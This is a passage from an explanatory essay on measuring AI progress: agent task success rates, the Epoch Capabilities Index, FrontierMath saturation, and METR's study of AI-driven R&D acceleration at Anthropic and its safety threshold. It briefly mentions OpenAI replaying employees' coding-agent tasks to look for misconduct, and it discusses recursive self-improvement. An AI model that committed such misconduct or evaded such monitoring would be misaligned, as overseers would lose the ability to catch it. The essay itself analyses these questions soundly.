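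The mix can also become easier as people learn what agents do well and stop asking for things that fail. This raises the success rate even if the models stay the same. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the rise from 23% to 46%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself gave the same warning.

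Such a shift is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The easiest and hardest kinds of work in OpenAI's reported breakdown differ by 54 points. If the models had not improved at all, about 43% of all requests would have had to move from the hardest kind to the easiest to raise the overall rate by 23 points. A change that large within seven months is possible but would be extreme. Smaller changes within each kind of work could also have contributed to the rise, for example if people learned to write clearer requests. The published data are therefore reasonable evidence that the models improved, but they can't show by how much, or whether progress at 80% success has really been slow.

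Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This suggests that agents can be very useful even when they fail at half of the longer tasks. But these opinions aren't conclusive, because the researchers were judging their own company's product, and the programmers in METR's study thought AI was speeding up their work when it was slowing them down.

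### Running the same requests again

OpenAI or Google could separate slow progress from a changing mix of requests by holding the requests fixed. The company would draw a random sample of requests from one month, save the instructions, code and tools as they were at the time, and run every new model on that sample. Any change in the success rate beyond chance would come from the models or their harness, and the company could hold the harness fixed as well.

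A few hundred requests would be enough to detect a large change. If two models' results differ on 30% of 300 independent requests and the newer one is 10 points better overall, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points. The company should also draw a new sample periodically and run older models on it. In the invented example, the autumn model is 19 points better than the spring model on the spring requests and 17 points better on the autumn requests. The two comparisons could differ more than this, since a model may have improved mostly on kinds of work that people rarely requested before.

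People from outside the company should judge the results without knowing which model produced them. They could mark the requests that were impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, and experienced researchers could attempt some of the tasks to show how long they take a person. This would replace several of the estimates in Naam's comparison with measurements. The judges would need access to confidential code, which companies may be reluctant to give.

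OpenAI has replayed its employees' coding tasks on a large scale to look for misconduct. Testing whether an agent can complete such tasks is harder, because the agent needs a working copy of the original environment and somebody has to judge the result. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a much smaller test of this kind, in which an employee picked three tasks that staff had already done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI systems to complete it alone. The employee chose tasks that would be hard for AI, so the results don't represent Epoch AI's work as a whole.

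Fixed samples also have weaknesses. The finished work may end up in a later model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, and this is an obvious risk for work in a company's own codebase. Testers also can't easily replay a task in which the researcher answered questions or changed the goal halfway through. Dropping such tasks removes some of the vagueness that makes real requests informative, and using a simulated researcher raises the problem the Oxford team found with simulated patients.

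An easier partial remedy would be to publish the number of requests and the success rate for each combination of task type, task length and month. Outsiders could then calculate what the overall success rate would have been if the mix of tasks had stayed the same. They would still miss changes within a category, such as harder bugs or clearer instructions, but they could test Naam's claim of a growing gap without seeing any confidential code.

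## Combining many benchmarks into one index: is progress speeding up?

A fixed test stops measuring improvement once models solve nearly all of it. This happened to the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, sorted into tiers by difficulty. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the top tier. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the technology site QbitAI. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

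The two percentages come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if every right answer to 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a model that scored 5% on the whole set would have scored about 9% on the sound problems (5/0.58), far below 97.6%.

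After a score of 97.6%, later models can gain at most 2.4 points. Even if the next model were as far ahead of Astra as Astra was of the best model of 2025, a chart of Tier 4 scores would suggest that progress had almost stopped. If Epoch AI replaced the test with a much harder one, the same model might score 5%, and the chart would start again near the bottom. Neither the plateau nor the restart would show how fast models were improving, so we need a scale that covers both tests.

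### How an index joins easy and hard tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Naam used to extrapolate time horizons, is such a scale. It gives every system an ability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the system scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability increases. With a slope of 1, two systems and two tests give these scores:

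| | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System of ability 0 | 50% | 5% |
| System of ability 3 | 95% | 50% |

When a system's ability rises from 0 to 3, its score on the easier test goes from 50% to 95%. When its ability rises by another three units, to 6, its score on the easier test only goes from 95% to 99.8%, while its score on the harder test goes from 50% to 95%. The system has improved by the same amount each time, but someone who looked only at the easier test would think it had nearly stopped improving.

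Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This works only if some systems have taken more than one test. Suppose system A took only the easier test and scored 50%, and system C took only the harder one and scored 95%. Their scores can't be compared without a system that took both. If system B scored 95% on the easier test and 50% on the harder one, then B is three units above A and C is three units above B, so C is six units above A. A chain of such comparisons links the models of 2023 to those of 2026.

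An error in one link affects every comparison that relies on it. If B had seen some of the easier test's answers in training, and would otherwise have scored 88%, its true lead over A would be two units, and C's lead over A would be five units instead of six. One leaked test distorts an index less when the index includes many benchmarks, but even a large index can't correct for contamination that raises the scores of all recent models on all tests.

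The newest models are also the hardest to place on the index, because they have saturated many of the tests. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to about 42 correct answers out of 43, with a Wilson interval from 88% to 99.6%. With a slope of 1, Astra's ability could be 2 to 5.5 units above the test's difficulty. A model that solved half of the 43 problems would have an interval about a third as wide, from 0.6 units below the test's difficulty to 0.6 above. The best model's position therefore depends mostly on the few tests it has not saturated.

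### What a point is worth

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores. Nor would doubling them all and halving every slope. The zero and the size of a unit are therefore arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

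Rates of progress on the index can be compared. If the best score rose by 8 points one year and 15 the next, the second rise would be almost twice the first whatever zero and unit Epoch AI had chosen. But it makes no sense to call a model with 165 points 10% better than one with 150, because that percentage depends on where zero is. Comparing rates still relies on the logistic formula, since a curve of another shape would space the models differently. Like the simple model of the ImageNet results, it also assumes that there is only one kind of skill.

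Equal gains in points are not necessarily equally useful. By the rule of thumb Naam used, a 5-point gain corresponds to about a doubling of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Three 5-point gains would take a model from one-hour tasks to two-hour, four-hour and then eight-hour tasks. Someone whose jobs all take 90 minutes would notice the first gain most, while someone with a day's work to hand over might notice only the last.

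Whether progress is "accelerating" can also depend on the scale. At a steady 15 points a year, a one-hour horizon would become eight hours after one year and 64 hours after two. This progress would be a straight line on a chart of points but a steepening curve on a chart of hours, with a gain of 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second. In debates about the index, acceleration means the line of points has become steeper.

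### The public trend

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by roughly 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, gave 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 125.8, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scored 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 167. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 points a year.

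Progress among public models therefore sped up in 2024 and has continued at about the same pace since. The rate of 16 points a year doesn't show a second acceleration, because it depends on only two models. If the estimate of Astra's ability were 2 points too high, the true rate would be 14 points a year.

Epoch AI also tested whether the apparent acceleration depended on the choice of curve. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including a straight line and one that bends upward, and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. These three results are not independent, because the same models and some of the same skills contribute to all of them. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, uses the Epoch index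 to check METR's trend because METR tests only coding, which AI companies concentrate on. It also finds that progress on the index became about twice as fast in early 2024.

Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. A new training method like the one behind these models can increase the rate of progress once without increasing it again. It also differs from a feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models.

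People often confuse three claims: that capability is growing, that its growth is accelerating, and that AI is causing the acceleration. An index that goes from 100 to 110 to 120 shows growth, and a third score of 125 instead of 120 would show acceleration. Scores alone can't show the cause, because hiring, a new method or AI assistants could all produce the same numbers. The public trend is good evidence of growth and of one acceleration in 2024, but it is almost no evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

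### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Evidence about the cause has to come from inside the companies. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November. The blogger Zvi reproduces METR's summary of the evidence, which included test scores for internal models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, surveys and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring research speed met the METR team frequently. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

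The unreleased models matter most to the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, labelled Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Public releases can be a poor guide to how far a company has got. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already available. Zvi thinks the internal models rule out the view that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, which he says someone could argue from the public models alone.

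METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. But if METR chose October 2025 because the scores began rising faster then, the interval is somewhat too narrow, since almost any noisy series appears to change pace at some date.

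Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The project's researchers disagreed among themselves, and METR had reason to expect a smaller speed-up because research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out.

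Anthropic had published lower figures. Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that the Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer, unreleased models. The three numbers don't show that the pace rose from 1.5 to 1.9 within weeks, because "at least 1.5" was a lower limit, the data differed, and METR's interval contains all three.

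METR's *Updates* page also lists a summary, dated 22 September, of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5. Such an evaluation covers a single model, whereas the November report covers the pace of the company's research. A reassuring result for the model therefore wouldn't contradict a finding that research had sped up.

Including unreleased models can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose a company progresses at a steady pace and releases each model three months after training ends. If an analyst dates the older models by release and the newest one by the end of training, 15 months of progress will appear to have taken 12, and the pace will seem to have risen by 25%. Analysts can avoid this by dating every model the same way.

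### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

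Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and added that it was hard to say exactly by how much.

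His second reason for the redactions is serious, because a report about dangerous acceleration could itself speed up Anthropic's rivals. It also suits a company that wants to keep its methods secret. It isn't obvious which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding of rapid progress may attract investors as well as worry regulators. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models. METR still needs Anthropic's permission for any later study of the same kind.

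### A slow start, or catching up

One objection is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which would make its normal progress look fast. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. Catching up with rivals could produce the same pattern, since a company that is behind can adopt methods others have already shown to work.

Suppose a company gained 10 points a year while the industry's best models gained 15. If the company then gained 19 a year as it caught up, its pace would be 1.9 times what it was before, but only 27% faster than the industry's steady 15. Once it had caught up, it would lose the advantage of copying others.

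The public index gives this objection some support. The best public models' scores on Epoch AI's index have not risen noticeably faster since late 2025, when the line for Anthropic became steeper. The difference might come from the unreleased models, which the public index leaves out, or from the two indexes' choice of tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how the indexes differ. He guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and more work for agents, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. He would give more weight to Anthropic's, because coding agents are more likely to speed up AI research. METR studied only one company, so its report can't separate these explanations. Putting OpenAI's and Google's internal models on the same index would help a great deal.

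### More money

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that higher spending could account for faster progress. Anthropic has used more computing power each year, but that growth alone isn't enough to make the line steeper. If every fourfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, a company that quadruples its training compute every year will progress along a straight line. To double its pace through compute alone, it would need a sixteenfold increase each year. METR is confident that no such change explains the acceleration.

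This answer covers the computing power used to train models, but money also buys staff, data and experiments. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, summarises METR's reply that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The argument is plausible for a single event but weaker for spending that continues to rise, and METR itself says it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The effects of spending and AI assistance are also hard to separate, because some of the money pays for running thousands of agents.

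### Tasks that are easy to check

Like METR's software tasks, the AECI favours work that is easy to check, which also makes it easier to train models on. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and says this emphasis is another reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Models did poorly on METR's later tests of research judgement, and Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal records suggests slower progress on real requests.

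The error could also go the other way. METR says that growth on the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' effects on real work. A small gain in points may make an agent dependable at a task it used to fail, so its users can stop doing that task themselves. We can't tell from the index which error is larger, because it contains only test scores.

### Staff who say they work twelve times as fast

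In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, the estimate for Mythos 5 was half that. According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

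METR (2026) had already criticised such evidence in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little information about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its earlier research on how badly people judge their own gains.

Even if the answers were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals would be compatible with a 1.9-fold gain for the company. Let f be the share of the work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and suppose the rest takes as long as before. Then

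overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/12)

If f is 52%, the overall speed-up is 1.9. If AI did that part of the work instantly, the speed-up would be only about 2.1, because the other 48% would take as long as before. Any further speed-up would then have to come from AI taking over the remaining work, such as choosing experiments or waiting for them to finish.

Records of output are less subjective than polls, but they need just as much interpretation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note giving his own opinion, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. On that assumption, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers under every economic model he tried, though others at METR disagree.

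In the bottleneck example for GitHub developers, by contrast, even unlimited code raised output at the next stage by only 26%. Kwa asks about researchers' total output, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the answer to Kwa's question depends on what else limits research, which a count of merged code doesn't measure.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR thinks most of the acceleration in October 2026 probably came from Anthropic's use of AI, and its best guess is about 80%. It is very uncertain about that number and believes other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told the researchers that AI mainly assists people and rarely completes research by itself, although METR saw signs that independent work by AI would soon matter more.

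The 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the earlier pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI would then have raised the pace from 1 to 1.72, and everything else would account for the remaining 0.18. The range is wide even if the 80% is exactly right. AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.4 if the total is 1.5, and to 2.44 if the total is 2.8.

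The evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that AI is the cause. METR reached its conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations, which works only if it considered all the important ones. The interviews and polls come from people who may overestimate their gains. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning about the 80% from the public version. A randomised trial inside the company, with research projects assigned by chance to use either the newest model or one from a year earlier, would be more convincing. But researchers would probably resist, as METR's programmers did, and a company competing with rivals has little reason to slow down half of its projects.

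METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no strong evidence of any, but its view changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the result. One year of scores is also too little to tell a single jump from a growing feedback loop. If the pace jumped to 1.9 times the old rate and stayed there, the total gain over the year would be the same as if it had risen evenly from 1.4 to 2.4 times. The following year would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the pace held at 1.9, but nearly three if the rise continued. Each new model METR can place on the index will help distinguish the two.

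### A safety threshold that depends on the answer

The cause matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, read the November report and concluded that the company had probably already crossed it.

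Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic next said, in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card dated 9 November, that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, in a document for investors, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based that decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

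Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about the company's direction. Both also fit METR's numbers. An AI contribution of 1.72 is just short of a doubling, but the uncertainty around it extends well past 2. If Anthropic had waited for a measurement clearly above the threshold, it might have crossed the threshold months before it could prove it had. Acting on a forecast lets the company prepare earlier, but it leaves outsiders with even less evidence to check the decision. McCandlish has said that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its models are improving and where the company stands against the policy.
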